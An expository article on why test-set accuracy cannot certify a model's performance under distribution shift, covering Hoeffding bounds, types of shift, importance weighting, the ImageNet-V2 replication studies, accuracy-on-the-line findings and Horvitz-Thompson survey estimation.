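# Estimating Error Under Distribution Shift: Why a Test Set Cannot Certify Performance on a Different Population

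## What a test set measures and what it assumes

Before a machine learning model is used, its developers usually run it on a test set, which is a set of labelled examples that they did not use to fit the model. The test error is the share of these examples that the model gets wrong. For most models, it is the main evidence that they work. But it is evidence about the population the test examples came from, and models are often used on a different one. A hospital may buy a diagnostic model that another hospital developed, or a lender may apply last year's credit-scoring model to this year's applicants. Statisticians call such a difference distribution shift.

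A model f takes an input x, such as a patient's record, and predicts a label y, such as whether the patient has a disease. A loss function scores each prediction against the true label, with higher scores for worse predictions. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of a fixed model is its expected loss over a stated distribution, which specifies how often each pair of input and label occurs. With 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

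The same model has a different risk on each population. The source distribution produced the available labelled data, and the target distribution is the one on which someone wants to know the model's performance. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) calls the expected loss over the target distribution the target risk. The source can be narrower than it looks. For example, a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so its labelled data describe approved borrowers, not all applicants.

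### The guarantee for a fixed model

An i.i.d. sample is a set of data points drawn independently, each from the same distribution. On such a sample the test error is an average of n losses, each of them 0 or 1, and its expected value equals the risk over the distribution that produced the sample. A single test set will still miss that value by some amount. Hoeffding, in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994), put a limit on how often a large miss can happen. In the two-sided form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, applied to losses between 0 and 1, the bound reads:

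P( |test error − its expected value| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 10,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So with 10,000 test points, the test error is within about 1.4 percentage points of its expected value at least 95% of the time. Halving that margin takes four times as many points.

The bound is cautious because it holds for any error rate. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Generalization in Classification*, compares it with the usual bell-curve approximation. For the same 10,000 examples, the approximation gives a margin of one percentage point in the worst case, which is an error rate of one half. For a model that is right 91.5% of the time, the margin is little more than half a point.

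The model must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test set. If a developer tries twenty models on the same test points and reports the one with the lowest error, that error tends to be too low because the model was selected partly by chance, and the calculation above no longer applies to it.

Independence and bounded losses are enough to show that the test error lies near its expected value. The target comes in only with the further assumption that this expected value equals the target risk, which is true if the test points come from the target. If they come from the source, Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but its interval is centred on the source risk. A larger test set narrows the interval around the source risk, however far that is from the target risk.

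### One model in two possible worlds

A small example shows how far test accuracy can be from accuracy on a different population. Inputs are of type A or type B, and the label is yes or no. The model answers no to every type A input and yes to every type B input. In the source population, those answers are correct for 95% of type A inputs and 60% of type B inputs. Type A makes up 90% of the source, so test accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

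Type A makes up only 20% of the target. Two possible worlds fit everything described so far. In the stable world, B cases are yes as often in the target as in the source, so the model's target accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. In the changed world, only 40% of B cases in the target are yes, so the model is right on 40% of them and its target accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%.

| | Type A | Type B | Overall accuracy |
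|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source inputs | 90% | 10% | |
| Share of target inputs | 20% | 80% | |
| Model right, source | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Model right, target, stable world | 95% | 60% | 67% |
| Model right, target, changed world | 95% | 40% | 51% |

A test set of 10,000 source points would give about 91.5% in both worlds, with the same margin of 1.4 points.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

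The standard names for kinds of shift come from splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels into two factors. The factors can be the frequency of each input and the frequency of each label given that input, or the frequency of each label and the frequency of each input given that label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) tabulates the main kinds of shift as a change in one factor while the other stays fixed.

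Under covariate shift, the frequencies of inputs differ between source and target, but the distribution of the label given the input (the label rule) is the same, as in the stable world. Under concept shift, the label rule differs. This happens in the changed world, where the mix of inputs differs too. The change in mix increases the effect of the new label rule. The new rule lowers accuracy by 16 points when type B dominates, but would have lowered it by only 2 points, from 91.5% to 89.5%, if type A had still made up 90% of inputs.

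Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes while the distribution of inputs given each label stays fixed. Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, uses diagnosis as the typical example. Diseases cause symptoms, so when a disease becomes more common, its symptoms do too, but people who have the disease show much the same symptoms as before. The textbook's rule of thumb is to assume covariate shift when the input causes the label and label shift when the label causes the input.

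The accuracy estimate depends on whether the analyst assumes label shift or covariate shift. In the source of the running example, 57% of yes cases are type B and 95.5% of no cases are type A, so the model is right on 57% of yes cases and 95.5% of no cases. In a different target, label shift has raised the share of yes cases from 10.5% to 50%. About 69% of this target's inputs are type A, and the model is right on 76% of all its inputs. An analyst who saw only that 69% of inputs were type A, and who assumed covariate shift, would compute 0.69 × 95% + 0.31 × 60%, or 84%, which is eight points too high. The observed inputs are consistent with both assumptions. Tasche (2023) describes the related task of estimating the mix of classes in the target as ill-posed for this reason. Joint distributions that match the observed inputs perfectly are indistinguishable, so the analyst has to restrict the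 candidates beforehand.

Sometimes the data can rule out an assumption. Under label shift, even a target made up entirely of yes cases would be 43% type A. The original target is only 20% type A, so label shift alone cannot have produced it.

The label rule for B cases can change in practice. Sometimes the meaning of a label varies, as with the names Americans in different regions give to soft drinks. A more ordinary cause is a variable that nobody recorded. Suppose type B contains two subgroups that the records do not separate, one with 80% yes cases and one with 20%. If the high-yes subgroup makes up two thirds of B in the source but one third in the target, the share of yes cases in B falls from 60% to 40%. The label rule for the recorded input has changed, even though neither subgroup has. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) attributes the prevalence of such shifts in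 tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders, and contrasts this with images, which people label consistently. Whether a shift is a covariate shift thus depends partly on which variables the input includes.

### Why more data cannot separate the two worlds

Suppose an analyst has any number of labelled source points and unlabelled target inputs. In both the stable and the changed world, 90% of the source points are type A, the model is right on 95% of the source A points and 60% of the source B points, and 20% of the target inputs are type A. Any calculation on these data has the same distribution of results in both worlds, so it cannot reliably return the correct target accuracy, which is 67% in the stable world and 51% in the changed one.

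*Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could distinguish this from no change by looking only at the pictures. Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that a model's accuracy on a new population can't be determined from unlabeled data without assumptions about how the population differs.

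Statisticians distinguish identification from estimation. A quantity is identified if the distributions one can observe, together with the assumptions, fix a single value for it. Estimation means approximating that value from a finite sample, and it improves with more data. With 10,000 unlabelled target inputs, the analyst learns the share of type A to within 1.4 points, and with a million, to within 0.14. More of the same data cannot reduce the 16-point gap between the worlds, because that gap is a failure of identification. If the analyst assumes that the label rule for type A is unchanged but assumes nothing about type B, target accuracy could be anything from 19% to 99%, and no amount of the same data would narrow that range.

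Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this for prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels that a classifier returns in place of a single guess. The goal is for the list to contain the true label at a stated rate for every class. They construct two targets with the same labelled source distribution and the same distribution of target inputs, but one class needs a looser cutoff in one target than in the other. A method without target labels must produce the same lists in both, so if it meets the required rate in both, its lists are needlessly long in one. A method could always meet the rate by listing every label, but those lists would be useless. The result does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift or label shift, because those assumptions exclude some of the targets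 that the data alone would allow.

By Hoeffding's bound, about 290 labelled points drawn at random from the target give a margin of 8 points. That is enough to separate 67% from 51%, which no quantity of source labels and unlabelled target inputs can do.

### Reweighting the source data

When the label rule is the same in both populations, the target risk is identified, and labelled source data are enough to estimate it once the change in inputs is known. Write S(x) and T(x) for the frequency of input x in source and target, r(y|x) for the shared label rule, and L for the model's loss on the pair (x, y). Summing over all pairs:

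target risk = Σ T(x) · r(y|x) · L

= Σ S(x) · r(y|x) · w(x) · L, where w(x) = T(x) / S(x)

The second line is the source average of the loss multiplied by the importance weight w(x). *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias* (Kouw, Krijthe and Loog, 2017) begins one step earlier, with the ratio of the joint frequencies of x and y, which includes the target's label rule divided by the source's. The assumption that the two rules are equal lets them cancel, leaving only the frequencies of the inputs. If the rules differ, the correct weight depends on target labels that nobody has.

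In the example, the weight is 0.2 / 0.9 = 2/9 (about 0.22) for type A and 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 for type B. A typical test set of 10,000 source points has 9,000 of type A, with 8,550 correct answers, and 1,000 of type B, with 600 correct. The weighted total of correct answers is 8,550 × 2/9 + 600 × 8 = 6,700. Dividing by 10,000 gives 67%, which is the correct target accuracy in the stable world, without using any target labels. The estimate depends heavily on the 1,000 type B points, so it varies more from sample to sample than the unweighted average does.

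Survey statisticians had long weighted people by the inverse of their probability of selection, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) brought this idea into supervised learning, though for fitting models rather than testing them. It shows that if the chosen family of models does not contain the true model, the best weight in large samples is the ratio of the input's density in the population to its density in the data, but unweighted fitting is best if the family does contain it.

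That second finding led some to argue that a flexible enough model makes weights unnecessary. Even if that is true for fitting, it is not true for testing, because a fixed model that errs more on B than on A has a different error rate in each mix of the two, however flexible it is. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) applied the weights to validation error, the error on held-out parts of the training data. They proved that the weighted error is almost unbiased under covariate shift for any loss, including the 0-1 loss. In one simulation they fitted straight lines to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2, and used validation error to choose how strongly to weight the fit. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing by weighted validation error gave a mean test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356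 for ordinary validation error and 0.069 for the best possible choices.

### Three conditions

The identity holds only if every input that can occur in the target has some chance of occurring in the source, a condition called overlap. Suppose the source had contained no type B. Type A would get a weight of 0.2, and the weighted error would be 0.2 × 5%, or 1%, against a true target error of 33% in the stable world. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that when overlap is missing and every loss is positive, the weighted risk is always below the true risk. The average of the correct weights is a warning sign here, because it is 0.2 over the source when it should be 1. But analysts commonly rescale weights to average 1, which would remove the warning and give an estimated accuracy of 95%. Overlap can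 also be too small to be useful, so Ulichney and Coston require the weights to stay below a fixed limit.

The weights must also be known. The proof by Sugiyama and colleagues takes them as given, but in practice they usually have to be estimated from data. When there are only two types of input, counting them is enough. But almost every photograph or long medical record is unique, so counting doesn't work. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) warn that estimating the two densities separately and dividing tends to work poorly when inputs have many dimensions, so they estimate the ratio directly.

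Dive into Deep Learning describes another way to estimate the weights, which is to pool equal numbers of source and target inputs and train a second classifier to tell them apart. In such a pool, eight of every nine type B inputs come from the target, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the weight for type B is 8. Errors at this stage are estimation errors, which more unlabelled inputs would reduce. For example, if the analyst puts the target's share of type A at 25% instead of 20%, the accuracy estimate moves from 67% to 68.75%.

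The last condition, that the label rule is unchanged, cannot be checked this way. In the changed world the weights are still 0.22 and 8, they still average 1, and the weighted accuracy is still 67%, but the true accuracy is 51%. Ulichney and Coston note that overlap is partly testable from the observable data, while an unchanged label rule is not directly testable. Analysts have to justify it from what they know about how the labels arise and what the recorded inputs leave out. A few hundred labelled target points could expose a change this large, but an analyst who has them can estimate the target risk directly and has much less need for the weights.

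## Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers have used since around 2010 to compare image classifiers. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in a thousand. For years researchers reported rising accuracy on the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether those scores would hold on new images of the same kind. They collected new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could, so the change of population was very mild.

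For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew new images from Tiny Images, the larger dataset that the original pictures came from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labelthe images, a job that paid students had done in the original project. For ImageNet, the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for images uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the images that showed a given class from grids of 48 candidates. At least ten workers judged each image.

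An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who tick it as belonging to its class. A clear photograph of a goldfish scores near 100%, and a blurred or mislabelled one scores low. Recht and colleagues mixed some original ImageNet images into the grids to measure the distribution of their selection frequencies, then picked ten new images per class to match it. This gave 10,000 new ImageNet images, now known as ImageNet-V2. They also collected 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

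### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows five of the ImageNet models, from the best of 2018 down to a method that predates modern neural networks.

| Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
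| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

The best model made 17 errors per hundred images on the original test set and 28 on the new one. Its top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 96% to 90%. The winning entry in the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored 89%, so the drop is equivalent to losing about five years of progress.

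The order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet slipped from first place to third, the model in fourth place moved up to first, and ResNet-152 stayed in 21st. A straight line describes the relation between old and new accuracy well:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

Both slopes are above 1, so each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original images came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones, and more accurate models had smaller drops.

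### Splitting the drop

Recht and colleagues split the rise in error into three parts. In the terms used here, with "old" and "new" for the original and rebuilt test sets and the distributions behind them:

new test error − old test error = (old risk − old test error) + (new risk − old risk) + (new test error − new risk)

The last bracket is sampling error. Nobody had tuned a model on the new images, so the usual guarantee for a fixed model applies. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval is at most about ±1 point and the 99.99% interval is only ±2, so sampling error cannot account for 11 points.

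The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the bias from years of choosing models by their scores on the same test images. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, the difference that remains if the two sets of images come from different populations. We cannot separate these two gaps for a single model because the old risk is unknown. Measuring it would require fresh images from exactly the original distribution, and nobody had set any aside.

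Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, it would have inflated theirs most. Their gains on the original images would then shrink on the new ones, and the fitted line would have a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1 on both datasets and concluded that most of the drop was a distribution gap.

They suggest two reasons why so much reuse of the test set did so little harm. Researchers may have used it with restraint, much as some competition rules require. Or the models may be too similar for selection among them to exploit quirks of the test images; on CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks made many of the same mistakes. Their data do not favour either explanation. They also point out a weakness in the slope argument. If tuning had caused about the same drop in accuracy for every model, the ranking and the slope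 would look the same.

The researchers found better evidence for a distribution gap by changing how they picked the images. They drew all the candidates from the same Flickr pool, checked the labels by hand, and varied only the rule for selection frequency.

| Rule for picking new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original spread | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
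| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the spread among all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested. Average selection frequency does not explain why the matched set was harder than the original, because it was 0.73 for the matched set, slightly above the 0.71 they measured for the original images.

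### Matching on a noisy measure

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) offers a statistical answer to the puzzle. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, which is the share of a very large number of workers who would select it. If seven or eight workers in ten select a Flickr image, that estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because most images in the Flickr pool have a lower true frequency. An original ImageNet image with the same estimate has already passed one round of filtering, so its true frequency is probably higher than the Flickr image's. Matching images by their estimates therefore tends to pair easier original images with harder new ones.

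They work this out in a toy model where s is an image's true selection frequency. In the Flickr pool, s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, a standard family for proportions. In ImageNet it follows Beta(α+1, β), which is the pool's density multiplied by s and rescaled. Keeping each pool image with probability proportional to s, the importance weight for selection frequency, therefore makes the pool match ImageNet's distribution of s.

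But s is hidden. With n workers, one sees only k, the number who ticked the image, and matching keeps the image with probability proportional to how common k is in ImageNet divided by how common it is in the pool. For these distributions, that ratio is proportional to k + α. An image with true frequency s gets ns ticks on average, so its chance of getting in is proportional to ns + α, when it should be proportional to s. The ns part filters as intended. The α part lets images in whatever their quality, and so carries the unfiltered pool into the new set:

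new set = n/(n+α+β) × ImageNet + (α+β)/(n+α+β) × pool

With ten workers and α = β = 2, an image's chance of getting in is proportional to 10s + 2. An image that 80% of workers would tick is 2.5 times as likely to get in as one that 20% would tick, but the correct ratio is 4. The pool's share of the new set is 4/14, or 29%. It would fall to 9% with 40 workers, but no finite number would bring it to zero. The readings used for the matching agree perfectly between the two sets, so comparing them cannot reveal the problem.

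Engstrom and colleagues collected new readings by showing each image from both sets to 40 workers, accepting only workers with a good record on earlier tasks. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set, which had led by 2 points in the 2019 data, now trailed by 4.5. Both figures are well above those of 2019, probably because of the stricter choice of workers and other changes to the setup, but the workers could not tell which set an image belonged to. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the 2019 data with five readings per image instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as it should if noise is the cause.

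They then reweighted the new images to estimate what accuracy would have been if the true frequencies had matched. Across their models, the average drop before any correction was 11.7 points. Reweighting by the 40-worker readings cut it to 5.7, but those readings are still noisy, so a smaller amount of the same bias remains. A jackknife brought the drop to 4.6. It leaves out one worker at a time to see how the estimate depends on the number of workers, then corrects for the trend. The last method models both the true frequencies and the noise in the readings, and it left 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained. That figure depends on the chosen family of curves, although they report that it was robust to changes in the number of parameters.

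The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting to the old test images, from some other difference between the sets, or from noise that the correction does not remove. For example, the model does not account for some workers being stricter than others. Also, two groups of workers, years apart, have approved the original images, while only one group has approved the new ones.

The correction also lowers the fitted slope for ImageNet from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the finding that better models gain more than a point on the new test for each point on the old one is no longer secure. A slope near 1 still gives no sign that later models overfitted more than earlier ones, which was the main concern. The correction does not raise any model's accuracy on the 10,000 new images. It attributes most of the drop to a difference between the old and new images that the people who built the new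 set had tried to remove and believed they had removed.

### Why accuracies fall on a line

The straight line also appears outside rebuilt test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data from elsewhere. They put accuracies on a probit scale, which converts each percentage into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, it accounted for 98.4%, with the new accuracy measured on images from 2016 to 2018 in the region where accuracy was lowest. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line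 but not off it.

Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty and every model a skill, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. If the difficulties in a test set themselves follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a model's accuracy on the set is

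accuracy = Φ( (skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is thus a linear function of skill, so accuracy on one set is a linear function of accuracy on the other. If the sets differ only in average difficulty, every model's probit falls by the same amount. The five models in the first table fit this pattern surprisingly well. Subtracting 0.34 from each old probit gives new accuracies of 72.9%, 67.1%, 62.2%, 43.0% and 23.5%, all within about a percentage point of the real ones.

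Between AlexNet and PNASNet, that uniform shift produces a slope of 1.13 on the ordinary percentage scale without any overfitting. A test set that is harder for every model by the same amount should give a slope slightly above 1, and when Engstrom and colleagues adjusted for most of the difficulty, the slope returned to about 1.

Miller and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers that separate two clouds of points. The shift can bring the clouds closer together, spread them out, and push them in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a given classifier uses, so the push barely affects it. The other two changes multiply every classifier's probit by the same factor. If the distance between the clouds shrinks to 70% and their spread stays the same, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%, and one with 80%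 falls to about 72%. The proof requires the direction of the push to be independent of the classifiers. If an adversary chooses the direction after seeing them, the linear relationship between their probits before and after the shift can disappear.

A rising line preserves the ranking of models, which helps someone choose between them, but it doesn't certify how accurate the chosen model will be. That requires the line's slope and offset, which these studies got from labelled data in the new setting. Some methods try to recover them from how often models agree on unlabelled data. A line fitted to one dataset can't be relied on for another. The ImageNet line predicts 89% accuracy for the best CIFAR-10 model on the new CIFAR-10 images, but the model scored 95.5%. Even for images from the same Flickr pool, the offset depended on the selection rule. Depending on the rule, models scored anywhere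 from 12 points below their old accuracy to 2 points above it.

### Where the line is weak or reversed

In some settings, even the ranking of models is unreliable. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The spread remained after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, but the study did not establish why models with similar accuracy on the training hospitals differed so much at the new one.

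Artificial corruptions gave mixed results. The line fit almost perfectly when fog was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, but it explained only 44% of the variation when plain random noise was added. They guessed from their theory that the fit was worse because plain noise changes the correlations between pixels, which the proof assumes stay the same up to scale. When they added noise with the same correlations as the pictures, the line explained 93% of the variation.

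Extra training data can put a model on a different line. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, models first trained on ImageNet fell on a different line from models trained from scratch. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without any training on it also formed their own line, with a smaller drop in accuracy on the rebuilt images. Newer systems often classify images by matching them to text descriptions. The text-matching version of *DINOv3* (2025) gets 82.3% on ImageNet this way, close to the best score in the 2019 study, and 85.4% on ImageNet-Adversarial, a set of photographs picked because an older network got them wrong. The 2019 line came from models trained on ImageNet's own labels, so it is a poor guide to how a model like this would do on the rebuilt images.

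The trend can also reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify whether handwritten digits were below five, colouring the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They flipped some of the training labels at random and trained the networks until they fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The new test data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that did better on data like the training data also did better on the new data when few labels had been flipped, but did worse on it when many had.

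More than 400 models trained on satellite images, where the region partly predicted the label, behaved the same way. When half the labels were subject to noise and the models had memorised them, models with higher accuracy in one setting tended to have lower accuracy in the other. Accuracy in the two settings rose together when the labels were clean and, though less closely, when training stopped before the models had memorised the noisy labels.

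To fit a wrongly labelled example, a model has to rely on features that have nothing to do with the true label, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. This does little harm as long as those features stay as they were in training, but when a shift changes them, the model's answers change too. For linear classifiers, they prove that the chance of error under such a shift grows with the number of nuisance features the model uses, provided that the shift tends to push against the model's answer and that the answer was not too confident before the shift. More data makes this worse when a fixed share of the labels is wrong, because there are more mistakes to memorise. In their simulations, larger training sets raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one.

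### Lines that depend on the benchmark

Two papers from 2025 question whether the line is good evidence about models. Both concern spurious correlations, patterns that help on the training data but fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model can miss patients who have not yet been treated.

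Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks do not test for this kind of failure. If chest tubes are as good a clue in the new hospital as in the old one, a model that relies on them does well in both, and models' accuracies at the two hospitals fall along a line. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold, but it persists in most of the benchmarks they examined. If they are right, a hospital can learn little from such a line about how a model will perform at a new site where the clue has stopped working.

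Another problem is that, even within a single benchmark, each point on the line is an average over many kinds of image. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on 71,433 from another. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the old X-rays and on all the new ones was 0.86. They searched for the subset of new X-rays with the lowest correlation and found 55,000, or 77% of the total, for which it was −0.60.

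A model can be worse than another on most of the images and still be better overall. If it is 4 points worse on three quarters of them and 20 points better on the rest, it is 2 points better overall.

A long enough search for a negative correlation will find one, so the images were chosen with one group of models and the correlation was measured on others, including models with a different architecture. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so the chosen subset isn't just a collection of hard or mislabelled cases. But the result was checked on new models and not on new images, and its size varies a great deal. On one benchmark of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clear reversal held only 6% of the images. Models that match images to text, used without training on these datasets, showed no reversal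 on any of the chosen subsets. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness, because the models' original training data may have included some of the images.

For the X-ray models trained in the usual way, though, the best choice depends on which patients matter. A hospital that picked the model with the best score elsewhere would probably get one of the better models for its patients as a whole, but one of the worse ones for the 77%.

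## Surveys with known and unknown selection probabilities

The researchers who rebuilt ImageNet had to infer from noisy readings how the original selection had worked. A survey designer can avoid that problem by choosing how likely each person is to enter the sample. The chances need not be equal. A health survey may include a larger share of older people than the population has, so that there are enough of them to study. As long as the designer records the chances, an unbalanced sample still gives an unbiased estimate for the whole population.

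### Dividing by the chance of selection

Take a population of N units, where unit i has the value yᵢ. The designer draws a random sample in which unit i has selection probability πᵢ. Let sᵢ be 1 if unit i is in the sample and 0 if it is not. In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed dividing each sampled value by its selection probability:

estimate of the mean = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · yᵢ / πᵢ

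A person with a 1 in 50 chance of selection thus counts as 50 people. Over repeated draws, the average of sᵢ is πᵢ, so the average of the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ πᵢ · yᵢ / πᵢ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ

which is the population mean. That is the whole proof that the estimator is unbiased. It treats the values yᵢ as fixed numbers, and the only randomness comes from the draw, which the designer controls. The values can be skewed, or related to the selection probabilities in any way, so the proof needs no model of the outcome. The draws do not have to be independent either, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The proof does require every unit to have some chance of selection, which is the overlap condition again, and the designer must know πᵢ for each sampled unit. If every unit has the same chance, the estimator reduces to the ordinary sample mean, as *On the Foundations of the Design-Based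 Approach* (2025) notes.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, of which 9,000 are routine and 1,000 complex, and a model errs on 5% of the routine records and 40% of the complex ones. Its true error rate is 8.5%. An auditor checks each routine record with probability 1/90 and each complex record with probability 1/10, which gives about 100 of each. A typical audit finds 5 errors among the routine records and 40 among the complex ones, a raw error rate of 22.5%. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate weights each error by the inverse of its record's selection probability, which gives (5 × 90 + 40 × 10) / 10,000, or 8.5%. Over repeated audits, the estimate averages to the true rate, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

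Importance weights for covariate shift depend only on the input, so they fail if selection also depends on the label. In a survey with known selection probabilities, the weights come from the designer's records, so selection may depend on anything, including the label.

### Selection probabilities and the error bound

In *Learning from Survey Training Samples*, Clémençon, Bertail and Papa (2019) call the weighted error rate the Horvitz-Thompson risk and aim to train classifiers by minimising it.

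 The resulting bound covers samples of fixed size n drawn by a standard scheme called rejective sampling. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family satisfies

|Horvitz-Thompson risk − population error rate| ≤ √(2κL/n) + 2κL/(3n)

Here L = ln(2/δ) + V · ln(N+1), where V measures how flexible the family is. The factor κ = (n/N) / (smallest πᵢ) is the average selection probability divided by the smallest. It equals 1 when all units have the same selection probability and 1.8 in the audit above. If the smallest probability is a tenth of the average, κ is 10, and the sample must be ten times as large to give the same bound. The bound is pessimistic when only a few units have such low probabilities, because those few can't affect the estimate much.

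Unequal chances of selection can also reduce error if the training is weighted. Clémençon and colleagues simulated 20,000 points in two classes, one much more scattered than the other. They gave points in the scattered class a 10% chance of selection and the others 1%, for a sample of 1,100. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, had an average test error of 18% when trained on this sample without weights and 2% with them. It had an error of 4% when trained on a simple random sample of the same size.

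An auditor with a separate test sample needs only the weights. Researchers who have to test a model on the same people they fitted it to must also correct the error on those people, which tends to be too low. Holbrook, Lumley and Gillen (2017), in *Estimating prediction error for complex samples*, combine the weights with Bradley Efron's correction, which adds to each person's error twice the covariance between that person's outcome and a transformed version of the model's prediction. The correction is large when the fitted model follows individual outcomes closely. Their Horvitz-Thompson-Efron estimator divides each corrected error by the person's selection probability and averages over the population.

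They applied it to NHANES III, a US health survey from 1988 to 1994 that oversampled young children, people over 60, Mexican Americans and Black Americans. They predicted poor kidney function from the outcomes of the most similar people in the data, and had to choose how many of these "neighbours" to use.

| Neighbours | Error on the fitted data | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.8% | 12.5% |
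| 20 | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| 30 | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| 40 | 11.6% | 12.1% |

The uncorrected figures favour 10 neighbours, which is the worst choice after correction. The other three are too close to separate.

The estimator failed in one simulation, where outcomes were noisiest for the inputs least likely to be sampled. Its average estimate of the gap between the error on new data and the error on the fitted data was 0.052, but the real gap was −0.007. Efron's correction applies to new outcomes at the inputs already in the sample, and this sample contained few inputs with noisy outcomes.

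### Basu's elephants

An estimator can be unbiased and still give a useless answer every time. The best-known example is a story in Basu's *The Circus Example* (1971). A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. Records from three years ago show that Sambo was the middle-sized elephant, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not a random sample. They compromise on a plan that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900.

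The draw picks Sambo, as expected, and the owner is ready to multiply his weight by 50. But the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the total is Sambo's weight divided by 99/100, which is barely more than Sambo weighs alone. If the draw had picked the largest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times that elephant's weight.

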